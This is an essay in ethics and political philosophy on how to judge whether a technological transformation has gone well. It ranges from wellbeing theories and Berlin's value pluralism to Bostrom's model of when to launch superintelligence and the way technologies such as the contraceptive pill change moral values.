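# What success would mean for a society being reshaped by technology

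## What it means to ask whether a technological change has gone well

A technological transformation is a change in what people are able to do that is large enough to rearrange how they work, raise children, fight wars or govern themselves. Steam power and the factory brought one about, as did printing and, within family life, reliable contraception. Historians can trace such a change without judging it, but whether it went well is a question for ethics and political philosophy, because the answer depends on a *success criterion*, a rule for deciding which outcomes, or which ways of reaching them, count as going well. Two people can agree on every fact about the Industrial Revolution, including the wages and the child labour, and still disagree about whether it was a success, because one judges it by what it led to and the other by what it did to the people who lived through it.

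Whether a technological change has gone well is an old question that has become harder to put off. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued in "Can We Survive Technology?" that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. The physicist Nielsen (2024) takes up this argument in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, writing that a deeper understanding of the world leads people to build technologies that give them more power both to improve it and to damage it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) adds that good intentions don't protect against harm, since the inventors of leaded petrol, DDT and CFCs all meant to help. In response to his research institute's motto, "The future, faster", he asks which future.

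In his essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill complains that few people are asking "What if we succeed?" about the race to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far beyond the best humans in every domain. He thinks a society could avoid every disaster and still end up with a much worse future than it could have had. Whether that counts as failure depends on the criterion for success.

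### Ways of judging a change

The outcome of a change is different from the process that led to it. Two neighbours might divide a shared garden into equal halves by talking it over. Alternatively, the stronger neighbour might move the fence while the weaker one is in hospital, and happen to put it in the middle. The gardens end up identical, so someone who looks only at outcomes has no reason to prefer either case, but most people would think that something went wrong in the second.

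Some philosophers think the same way about history as a whole. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes Robert Adams, who held that the shape of human history matters beyond the quality of life of any one population taken "in isolation from how it got that way". Even writers who focus on outcomes tend to accept that how those outcomes are reached also matters. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says he does not think people should always maximise the good, whatever the means.

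A criterion can also set a minimum to stay above, a goal to reach or a direction to move in. A household might resolve never to miss the rent, to own a house by a certain year, or to owe less each year. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the others, since many families pay the rent for forty years and still own nothing, and a family whose debts are shrinking can lose its home in a bad month. Under the *minimal criterion*, which sets only a minimum, a society's transformation succeeds if it avoids catastrophe.

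It can be hard to tell whether a society is moving in the right direction. Bostrom would rather humanity aim for a path with good odds of avoiding the worst outcomes than for a "sustainable" state, meaning one it could stay in for some time. But he does not think that more technology, insight or international coordination is always an improvement. A civilisation that acquires a very destructive capability before it has learned to coordinate may be doomed, even though acquiring the capability looked like progress.

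Judging an outcome is also different from judging the decision that led to it. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has made a bad decision, even though the outcome was good. People often find it hard to separate the two. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to participants, told them how each had turned out, and asked them to rate the thinking behind it. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome should not have affected their ratings, but they rated the thinking higher when things had turned out well. The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692, also found that outcomes affected the ratings. Baron and Hershey acknowledge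 that it can be reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome when nobody knows what the decision makers knew. In that case, a space shuttle crash is some evidence that somebody decided badly.

Whether a technological change turned out well is a different question from whether the risk was worth taking, and the difference matters a great deal for dangerous technologies. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". No war came, so the crisis ended well, but if Kennedy was roughly right, the gamble was appalling. Philosophers call the first judgement *ex post* (after the event) and the second *ex ante* (before it).

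People who have to decide about a technology must rely on estimates made in advance, which may be wrong. In 1946 physicists correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Eight years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed one isotope of lithium was inert. Nielsen is glad the mistake was about the lithium and not the atmosphere. Bostrom argues more generally that when an analysis puts the probability of disaster extremely low, most of the real risk may lie in the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

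### Good for whom, and over what span

A bypass that takes lorries out of a town helps the residents but may ruin the café on the old road, and it may still be good overall. Someone who calls a technology "good for people" usually hasn't asked which people it is good for, or how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

Something might also be good without being good *for* anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a kind of goodness but does the painting no good. *Welfarism* is the view that only wellbeing has ultimate value. A case that Bostrom uses to make a point about moral uncertainty also tests this view. In it, an event reduces the variety of living species but has no effect on humans or on any other being whose interests count. A consistent welfarist sees no loss there, but people who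 do see one will want a success criterion that counts more than welfare.

Even a welfarist still has to say what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three accounts.

According to *hedonism*, a life goes well for someone to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences for the rest of their life, with no way to tell that they weren't real. People who would refuse to plug in seem to care about something besides how life feels.

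According to *desire theories*, people's lives go well when their preferences are satisfied. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what they want from a machine that makes them think they have written one. But people can want things out of ignorance, like a monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to stay because he cannot picture any other life.

According to *objective list theories*, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. Critics find this elitist. Some defenders compromise by saying that the items on the list benefit only people who also enjoy or want them.

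Whether a change has gone well also depends on how far ahead we look. A family that sells its woodland to pay for one comfortable decade has done well by the parents and perhaps badly by the grandchildren. For a whole species, the stakes can look enormous. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of normal length.

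People disagree about how much that number should matter. It matters most to those who judge a world by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Greaves points out that the implications are much less clear on a "person-affecting" view, which holds roughly that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. People who will never exist have not obviously lost anything. Others give preventing suffering so much priority over creating happiness that a longer future is not clearly a gain.

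### Existential catastrophe and lock-in

An *existential catastrophe* is the extinction of humanity, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Bostrom, whose work made the idea prominent, divides such catastrophes into four classes using "technological maturity", his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
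- It survives but never gets there ("permanent stagnation").
- It gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair ("flawed realization").
- It gets there in good order and later ruins its prospects for good.

The concept of existential catastrophe is partly a value judgement because it includes flawed realization, which nobody can recognise without first deciding what a good realization would be like. An observer with no moral opinions could in principle recognise extinction or stagnation, though. Bostrom also allows that an existential catastrophe could be a good thing, for instance by forestalling a worse one, so such a catastrophe is not bad by definition.

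*Lock-in* happens when values, institutions or a division of power become effectively permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, explains that a society can be locked in even when its rulers could change course, if they never will. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which it is notably uncertain before lock-in how some feature of society will turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have any real chance afterwards. On this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree. It can also be welcome, as a permanent end to slavery would be.

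People can live through a lock-in without noticing. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows it is permanent. Everyone else keeps organising resistance and hoping for a recovery, which is rational given their evidence, but no recovery is possible. On the most natural reading, the disaster happened when the dictators took over, although if everyone else ever found out, the discovery would feel like the disaster.

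### Three societies to test a criterion on

Later sections try out success criteria on three imaginary societies.

- **Society A** keeps out dangerous technology. It is safe and free, and it is poor: people say what they like, choose their own government, work hard and die of illnesses that a richer society could cure.
- **Society B** is rich and its people are contented. They live under an authority that nobody, inside it or outside it, can ever change.
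- **Society C** is rich, free and quarrelsome. In every century it runs a 1% risk of ruin, meaning an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a reader's first ranking, made without much thought, is C, then A, then B. That ranking already depends on many philosophical judgments.

Putting B last means deciding that something outweighs wealth and contentment. A hedonist would find that hard to accept, since B's people feel fine and face none of C's danger. A desire theorist needs to know whether B's people want the power to change their rulers. They may not, since Forethought expects that the subjects of a dictatorship with very advanced AI would probably endorse it because its rulers would have designed them to. Someone who counts self-government as an objective good will think that B's people are missing something however happy they are, and someone who cares about process will ask how the authority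 came to power. The scenario stipulates that B is locked in. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much it lacks, and Bostrom allows for a flawed future full of very happy minds in which some other crucial ingredient is missing.

Putting C first means accepting its risk of ruin, which builds up over time. If the risk stays at 1% a century, C has a 99% chance of surviving the next century, about a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years, and about an even chance of surviving 6,900 years. Its chance of surviving 100,000 years, a short time compared with Parfit's billion, is less than one in 20,000. Someone who thinks mainly of the people now alive can reasonably accept a 1% risk in exchange for wealth and freedom, while someone who counts every future generation equally may find it intolerable. A lot also depends on whether the risk rises or falls. If C halved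 its risk each century, its chance of never coming to ruin would be about 98%.

A's place in the ranking depends on whether its people could change their minds and adopt the technology, which the reader has to decide. If they could, A may be a cautious society taking its time. If humanity will never develop beyond A, Bostrom would class it as permanent stagnation, in the same broad category as extinction, even though its people are safe and free. Some readers will take that as a reason to rank A lower, and others as a sign that something is wrong with the category.

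The ranking also depends on which question readers thought they were answering. Someone choosing where to be born might pick B for its comfort but refuse to impose it on anyone else. Someone steering a real society, unsure which values are right, might rank B lower because it is the only option that can never become anything else. Similar reasoning underlies MacAskill's "viatopia", his name for a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Two readers may also rank B last for very different reasons, one because its people do not govern themselves and the other because later generations will have no way to correct a mistake.

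## Values that technology can set against each other

Health, money and education help with almost any goal. Girls who hope to become nuns, surgeons or celebrities will all do better if they learn to read and don't catch polio. Their parents may disagree completely about what makes a life good and still vote for the same school and clinic. People can therefore work together for generations without discovering how far apart their goals are.

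Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, apply this point to the three accounts of wellbeing. Today a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist would give similar advice on how to help a poor family, because money and medicine tend to bring the family more pleasure, more of what it wants and more time for friendship. They would give very different advice to a civilisation able to design its own members. Such a civilisation could fill the world with "happiness machines", blissful beings that have no real autonomy and never grow. A hedonist, who thinks only conscious experience matters, would say that a society that spends its resources on scholarship and friendship instead is wasting most of them, while an objective list theorist who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would consider the happiness machines a waste.

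Features that usually go together can conflict when people push hard for one of them. Among ordinary cars, the faster ones are often more comfortable too, because both features cost money and rich buyers want both. A Formula One car is extremely fast, but it is uncomfortable and seats only one person. In the same way, a society with fine control over minds, bodies and populations can pursue one value at the expense of others. People who had always agreed that things should get better then discover that they meant different things by "better".

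### Pleasure against reality and autonomy

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, and the machine gives them only the feeling of having done them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with something deeper than what other people have built.

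A hedonist can answer that people refuse to enter the machine because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. Only about half of those who were told nothing specific about their real lives wanted to leave. This counts against the view that contact with reality matters more than almost anything else. It also counts against the hedonist, since about half of this group would have given up a life they knew for one they knew nothing about, apparently because it was real.

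Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is a harder case because the citizens of its World State really do the things they experience, including work and sex. The authorities breed and condition them to like their lives, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining sadness. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, says that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't actually write one in the experience machine, whereas the World State prevents its citizens from wanting to. A desire theorist who objects to the machine therefore has no obvious objection to the World State, and has to add some condition about where desires come from.

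In *Brave New World*, when an outsider named John claims the right to be unhappy, the World Controller Mustapha Mond replies that he is also claiming the right to catch typhoid. The reply is fair, because anyone who puts autonomy above comfort should be able to say roughly how much disease they would accept for it.

### Freedom from toil against purpose

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off and could manage on a fifteen-hour week. He was roughly right about income but wrong about hours, since most full-time workers in rich countries still work well over thirty hours a week. But he was mainly interested in what people would do with their free time, which he thought they would dread. He quoted a charwoman's epitaph, in which she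 looked forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever" while others sang, and remarked that such a life would be tolerable only for those who did the singing.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), thinks most people would be better off without jobs. He worries more about machines taking over what people would do instead. If machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve the social problems, people contribute less and less to the good that happens in the world. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes "shallow" redundancy, in which nobody needs to work for a living, from "deep" redundancy, in which even leisure loses its practical point because nobody has to exercise to be fit or study to know things.

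Suppose a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for a childhood cancer, and a machine finds it in an afternoon. Nobody would delay the cure for her sake, and she wouldn't want them to. She has still lost her purpose, which depended on other people being ill, and money can't replace it.

Danaher's preferred answer is games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Mountaineers don't want a lift to the summit, and people kept playing chess after computers became unbeatable. Bostrom also thinks life could remain meaningful, with purposes that people set for themselves or take on because others want them to. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom suspects that most readers of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* will have a reaction closer to "yuck".

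The disagreement is partly over whether a purpose has to meet someone's need. The researcher could take up chess and become very good at it, but no child will die if she loses. People who think achievement is what matters can say that she has swapped one worthwhile challenge for another, while those who think being useful to others is a separate good will say that this good disappears in a world where nobody needs help.

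### Liberty against equality when enhancement is for sale

Suppose a clinic offers a treatment that gives a child forty extra years of healthy life and costs as much as a house. If the government allows the sale, a rich child can expect to outlive her poor classmates by four decades. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a more extreme future in which some groups live short, natural lives alongside others whose lives are extraordinarily long and wonderful. If inequality is bad in itself, they write, such a world could be a moral catastrophe even though nobody in it is worse off than people are today.

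If the government bans the treatment, the children are equal because the rich ones die sooner. Derek Parfit called this the "levelling down objection". Anyone who thinks equality is good in itself has to see something good in taking a benefit away from one person and giving it to nobody. An egalitarian can reply that the gap also matters for its effects, since people who live forty years longer would hold property and public office for longer. The strength of this reply depends on the enhancement, because some benefits depend on other people going without. Growing ten centimetres taller wouldn't help a child see better at a concert if every other child grew as much, but living forty years longer would benefit them all.

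The state could pay, as it does for vaccines, but some of the conflict would remain because some parents would refuse on religious grounds and their children would fall behind. The state would then have to override those parents or accept the gap.

Both sides can also appeal to liberty. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin distinguished *negative* liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from *positive* liberty, which he defined both as the ability to pursue one's goals and as self-rule. A ban reduces the negative liberty of parents who can pay, while an open market leaves poor children unable to do things that their classmates can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* explains that he considered both kinds of liberty genuine values, although readers often take him to have been for the first and against the second. He later regretted not saying more about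 the exploitation that people had defended in the name of negative liberty.

### Human gain against animals, nature and digital minds

Cheap meat benefits the people who eat it, but industrial farming produces it by making tens of billions of animals miserable every year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. Suppose there are forty billion such animals, or about five for every person alive. For their suffering to cancel out the gains, each animal's misery has to count only a fifth as much as one person's gain. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to think that a chicken's suffering counts for much less than that.

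The dispute over nature is about whether something can matter even if it can't suffer. On some environmentalist views, it would be best for humanity to leave most of the reachable universe alone for ever, as a nature preserve. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would see that preserve as an almost total loss. The two sides could divide the stars between them, but each would think most of the other's share was wasted or ruined.

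Digital minds, meaning software with experiences or interests of its own, may never exist. If they do, giving them the equality they may be owed could end human self-government. People might own them and use them as they please, as they do with software now. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this could be wrong even if the minds enjoyed their work, because owning a being that has moral status may be wrong in itself. But if the law gave each of them a vote, a mind that can copy itself could quickly become a million voters, and humans would soon be a small minority in their own elections. Agreement about values wouldn't settle the matter, because nobody knows how to tell whether a program feels anything, and those who profit from owning such programs would have a strong motive to conclude that they don't.

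### A larger population or a happier one

If people could copy and run minds cheaply, a society could also choose the size of its population in a way that none can now. With the same resources, planners could support a few minds in luxury or many on much less. For example, suppose the choice is between 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 90 each and 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 20 each, where anything above zero is a life worth living.

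On the *total view*, the better population is the one with more wellbeing altogether. On the *average view*, it is the one with more wellbeing per person. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. With a critical level of 15, the smaller population scores (90 − 15) × 10 = 750 and the larger one scores (20 − 15) × 100 = 500.

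| View | 10 billion at 90 | 100 billion at 20 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (billions of units) | 900 | 2,000 | Larger |
| Average (units per person) | 90 | 20 | Smaller |
| Critical level of 15 (billions of units) | 750 | 500 | Smaller |

The critical-level result depends on where the level is set. At 13 the smaller population is still better, by 770 to 700, but at 12 the larger one is better, by 800 to 780. Nobody can measure wellbeing finely enough to tell those two levels apart.

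Each of the three views has implications that are hard to accept. On the total view, a world of a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than the world of 10 billion at 90. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". On the average view, adding another billion people with a wellbeing of 80 to the 10 billion would make the world worse, even though the new people would have excellent lives and harm nobody. On the critical-level view, a person with a wellbeing of 10 makes the world worse by existing, despite being glad to be alive. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a strange case of this, in which a future full of happy but very short-lived beings is worse than a future with no one in it.

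### People alive now against people who may come later

All three views allow possible people to count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead examines the implications of a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

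His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine lowers everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which exceeds 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. This break-even point for life expectancy depends on how good the medicine is. If a successful launch raised the remaining years only from 40 to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

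A second model allows for waiting. Safety research lowers the risk each year, while people continue to die at the usual rate. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. The answers also depend on how much people care about the distant future. With a 50% risk that never falls, launching at once gives the longest life expectancy, but someone who discounts future years at 3% a year should never launch, because centuries of extra life are then worth much less. After adding further complications, Bostrom tends to favour moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before using it fully, when researchers could study the real system. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

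Interests differ even among people alive today. If a treatment would add 20 years to anyone's life, then by the same break-even rule a man with 5 years left gains from the gamble at any risk below 80%, but a child with 75 years left gains only if the risk is below about 21%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward.

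Counting possible people in full gives an equally extreme result in the other direction. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes and disputes an argument from Bostrom's earlier work. By that argument, if humanity could one day settle space and support more than 10<sup>23</sup> lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion would save more than 10 billion lives in expectation. That is more than the number of people alive, so the reduction in risk would be worth letting all of them die early, provided that humanity continued.

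Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, has two main objections to Bostrom's paper. First, it leaves out much of what living people want. Haggstrom cares about future generations, but the calculation omits that preference even though he is alive now. Second, Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks a gamble with everyone's life should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. In the surgery case, the patient normally decides, and only the patient's life is at risk. This second objection would hold even if the gamble were a good one for every person alive.

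In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic pointed out that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. The critic also suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. Most would presumably call that a catastrophe, although it would not make any existing life shorter or less comfortable. Another commenter doubted that people care so much about the long run, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. The survey is better evidence than the birth rates, since a couple with one child may still care a great deal about whether humanity survives.

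Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different moral theories have delegates. That seems a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. But somebody still has to decide how much weight the stance gets, and that decision could move the best launch date by centuries.

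### Berlin's argument, premise by premise

Berlin used the word *monism* for the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way of finding it, and that all the true answers fit together. If monism is right, each of these conflicts has a correct solution, though perhaps nobody has found it yet. Berlin's alternative, *value pluralism*, has three premises and a conclusion.

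1. There are several basic goods, and none of them is just a form of another.
2. These goods really do conflict, even when everyone understands them correctly.
3. There is no common scale on which to weigh them, and no good that always comes first.
4. So there can be no perfect whole, meaning a life or society that has all of them in full.

A monist can deny the first premise by saying that friendship and knowledge matter only because of something else, such as pleasure. The experience machine is the best evidence against this, though De Brigard's result makes it weaker than it looks. A monist might instead say that the one basic good is flourishing, and that friendship and knowledge are parts of it. But if someone sometimes has to give up one part of flourishing for another, then flourishing still contains more than one value.

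A monist can object to the second premise by saying that goods conflict only because resources are scarce. Scarcity is often the cause. Towns that burned coal had to choose between warm houses and clean air until better heating ended the conflict. But more wealth won't help a judge who wants to be both just and merciful, because she can't give a man the full sentence he deserves and also let him off. Ronald Dworkin argued instead that values stop conflicting once people understand them properly. On his view, a law against murder takes away no liberty worth having, and perhaps a fair ban on buying enhancements wouldn't either. Berlin thought that removing every conflict this way would change the values so much that it amounted to abandoning them.

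Regret is better evidence than conflict that there are several goods. Conflict alone doesn't prove it, since even a hedonist, who values only pleasure, faces a conflict when he has two children and one ice cream. A woman who gives up music to look after her father may be sure that she chose rightly and still miss the music, whereas somebody who swaps a £10 note for a £20 note has nothing to miss.

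The third premise is that goods are *incommensurable*, and philosophers disagree about how much Berlin meant by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three readings. On the weak reading, nobody can measure goods against each other, but they have a fixed order of importance. On the moderate reading, there is no fixed order and no master scale, though people can still compare goods sensibly in a particular case. On the radical reading, people can't compare goods at all and can only "plump" for one, as Berlin sometimes put it. He clearly meant more than the weak reading, but he wasn't consistent about how much more.

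The choices people make between goods show what they chose, but not that there was a correct price before they chose. This applies even to the monist's argument that people weigh goods all the time, as when a government that will spend £2 million on a crash barrier to save one life, but not £20 million, seems to have put a price on a life.

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers another way to understand such choices. She argues that two options can be *on a par*, which means that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo seem so different that neither was the more creative artist. If they were equally creative, anyone slightly more creative than Mozart would also be more creative than Michelangelo. That seems wrong, so they aren't equal. But they are still comparable. A terrible painter is plainly worse than Mozart, and if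 he improved a little at a time until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would be odd if one tiny improvement suddenly made him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concludes that there must be a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal.

If Chang is right, Berlin can keep the moderate reading and should drop the radical one. A society that values achievement and one that values contentment could be on a par, and making everyone in one of them slightly richer wouldn't settle which was better. The main rival explanation is vagueness. Perhaps there is no fact about which artist was more creative, just as there is none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. A monist could then still believe in a single, imprecise scale. Under both explanations, we would expect people to hesitate and small improvements not to settle the comparison, so it's hard to think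 of a case that would decide between them.

Berlin's conclusion that there is no perfect whole is one source of his hostility to utopias. A critic in the Mises Review objects that people who believe in a perfect life usually claim that one good outranks the rest, as Aristotle arguably thought contemplation did, and not that such a life contains every good. The critic is right about what many monists believe, but the objection works only if one good always comes first. Berlin's third premise denies that, so his conclusion still follows if his premises are true.

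### Whether success is undefinable or only plural

There may be no perfect holiday, since nobody can spend the same week alone in the mountains and at a crowded party, but a week of food poisoning is still a bad one. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished an option that is at least as good as every other from an option that no other is better than. If some goods are incommensurable, there may be several options that no other is better than, but none that is at least as good as all the rest. A society would then succeed if no other were better, and two very different societies could both succeed.

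This rules out some things, but very few on its own. A version of Society C with half the risk of ruin, and no other difference, is better than C however much weight anyone gives to safety. But Society A is safer than C but poorer, so neither beats the other on everything, and with enough goods on the list, hardly any society would beat another on all of them. To get further, a pluralist needs to compare goods case by case, as the moderate reading allows, or set a minimum.

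Berlin thought the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering, and that beyond this people should look for compromises that keep anyone from facing intolerable choices. He also denied that pluralism makes values a matter of taste, like preferring black coffee to white. He thought human beings share enough to understand one another's values even when they choose differently, and to agree in condemning slavery or the Nazi gas chambers. His account of where values come from is less clear, since he held both that people create them and that they are objective.

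Society B is the difficult case, because nobody there need suffer much and the only obvious fault is that its rulers are permanent. John Gray argues that if pluralism is true, liberty is just one good among others, and liberalism has no claim to be right for every society. Berlin's answer was that where no single choice is right, a ruler can't justify force by saying it makes people choose correctly, and that people will want to make such important choices themselves. But the people of B may not want to. To count B as a failure, a pluralist also has to believe that choosing for oneself is central to being a moral agent. Berlin believed this, but it doesn't follow from pluralism.

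## When a technology changes the values used to judge it

The people of Society B may not want to replace their rulers because those rulers raised or designed them not to want to. Ordinary technologies can also shape people's values, though more mildly and usually without anyone planning it. People adopt a new device, their habits change, and within a generation or two they approve of things their grandparents thought shameful. The grandchildren see progress where their grandparents would have seen a disaster. Neither is a neutral judge, since the grandparents grew up with the old customs and the grandchildren with the technology that displaced those customs.

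Philosophers call a change in moral standards brought about by a technology *techno-moral change*. Swierstra (2013) observes in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* that people follow most moral rules out of habit. A technology can disturb the habit by letting people break a rule without suffering for it, revealing a harm they hadn't noticed, or turning a matter of luck into a choice. People then argue about the rule, and they may or may not settle on a new one. Hosts used to offer guests cigarettes as a courtesy, until research showed that smoking was harmful. Transplant surgeons needed donors who were dead but whose organs still worked, which was nearly impossible under the old definition of death. After some years, a new definition, "brain death", made the operations acceptable.

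Many forecasters assume that technology will change a great deal while values barely change. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* proposes a systematic study of how values are likely to change and how they should. One objection is that nobody can step outside their own moral outlook. Danaher replies that historians regularly work out what it was like to hold beliefs they reject. But someone who understands two outlooks perfectly still has to decide which one to judge by, and Danaher accepts that the objection is more worrying when the question is how values should change.

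### The contraceptive pill

When the pill reached the Netherlands in about 1963, the prevailing view was that sex belonged within marriage and was for having children. Abortion was a crime, and the law did not recognise rape within marriage. A few decades later most Dutch people accepted sex before marriage, couples planned their children, and a husband who raped his wife could go to prison.

Part of the explanation is that the pill removed the penalty for breaking the rules, an unwanted pregnancy. But condoms had existed since the Middle Ages, so Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, asks what was different about the pill and answers in roughly four steps.

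1. Private opinion had already begun to shift by the early 1960s, although the public rules had not.
2. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives, because unreliable ones led to unwanted pregnancies and so to abortions. The pill was very reliable, so the same worry became a reason to prescribe it.
3. Women didn't take the pill at the moment of having sex, and some took it for medical reasons, which made it less of a taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it, and it is unlikely that they all wanted looser sexual morals.
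4. More people could now take the old rules less seriously, and views that had been marginal became respectable.

On this account, the pill shifted the balance between values that people already held. Swierstra adds that many Dutch people still live by the morals of the 1950s, while others had abandoned them long before the pill. The pill also had disadvantages for some women, since a wife whose husband dominated the marriage could no longer refuse sex by pointing to the risk of pregnancy.

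The doctors' hope that the pill would prevent abortions illustrates how a standard can change. According to van de Poel, the abortion rate hardly changed. One explanation is that once people could plan pregnancies, they became less willing to accept unplanned ones. A doctor who prescribed the pill in 1963 to prevent abortions would have been disappointed, but a later doctor who thought of pregnancy as something a woman plans might have seen nothing wrong with the same figures.

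Van de Poel points out that someone can accept this whole explanation of the change and still regard it as moral progress, moral decline or neither.

### Choosing to become someone else

The same problem arises for individuals. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to turn the reader into a vampire. All the vampires the reader consults are delighted with their new lives, including a friend who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting.

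Normally, a person choosing rationally estimates how good each outcome would be, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that this method fails in two ways for someone deciding whether to become a vampire. How good an outcome is for someone depends partly on what it is like to live through, and nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one. Becoming one also changes what a person cares about, so they have to choose between following their present preferences and their future ones. Vampires' testimony doesn't help much, because becoming vampires may have changed what they want. Paul thinks that having a child or emigrating can pose the same problem. Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), an interview with her, extends the question to social media, where people's preferences before they join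 may differ from their preferences afterwards.

Several replies deal only with the first difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe, so looking seems reasonable. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But a box could also please people by changing what pleases them, and an accurate prediction that someone will enjoy being a vampire doesn't settle whether they should become one.

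The philosopher Richard Pettigrew addresses the second difficulty by combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. A society could try the same with generations. Suppose that, compared with no change, the people before a change rate it at −6 and the people after it at +8. If both count equally, the average is +1 and the change is worth making. If the earlier people get 60% of the weight, the result is −0.4 and it isn't. Weighting generations by population would let later ones decide almost everything, since they may include far more people. Society B's founders could also make a change come out as worthwhile by designing people who approved of it strongly enough.

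Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future self as somebody else. For a society this objection mostly disappears, because later generations really are other people, but that also makes the choice harder to justify. Paul instead argues that people can rationally choose a transformative experience if they value finding out what it is like. That may be a good enough reason for someone to choose such an experience for themselves, but it's a poor reason for a government to impose one on a million people.

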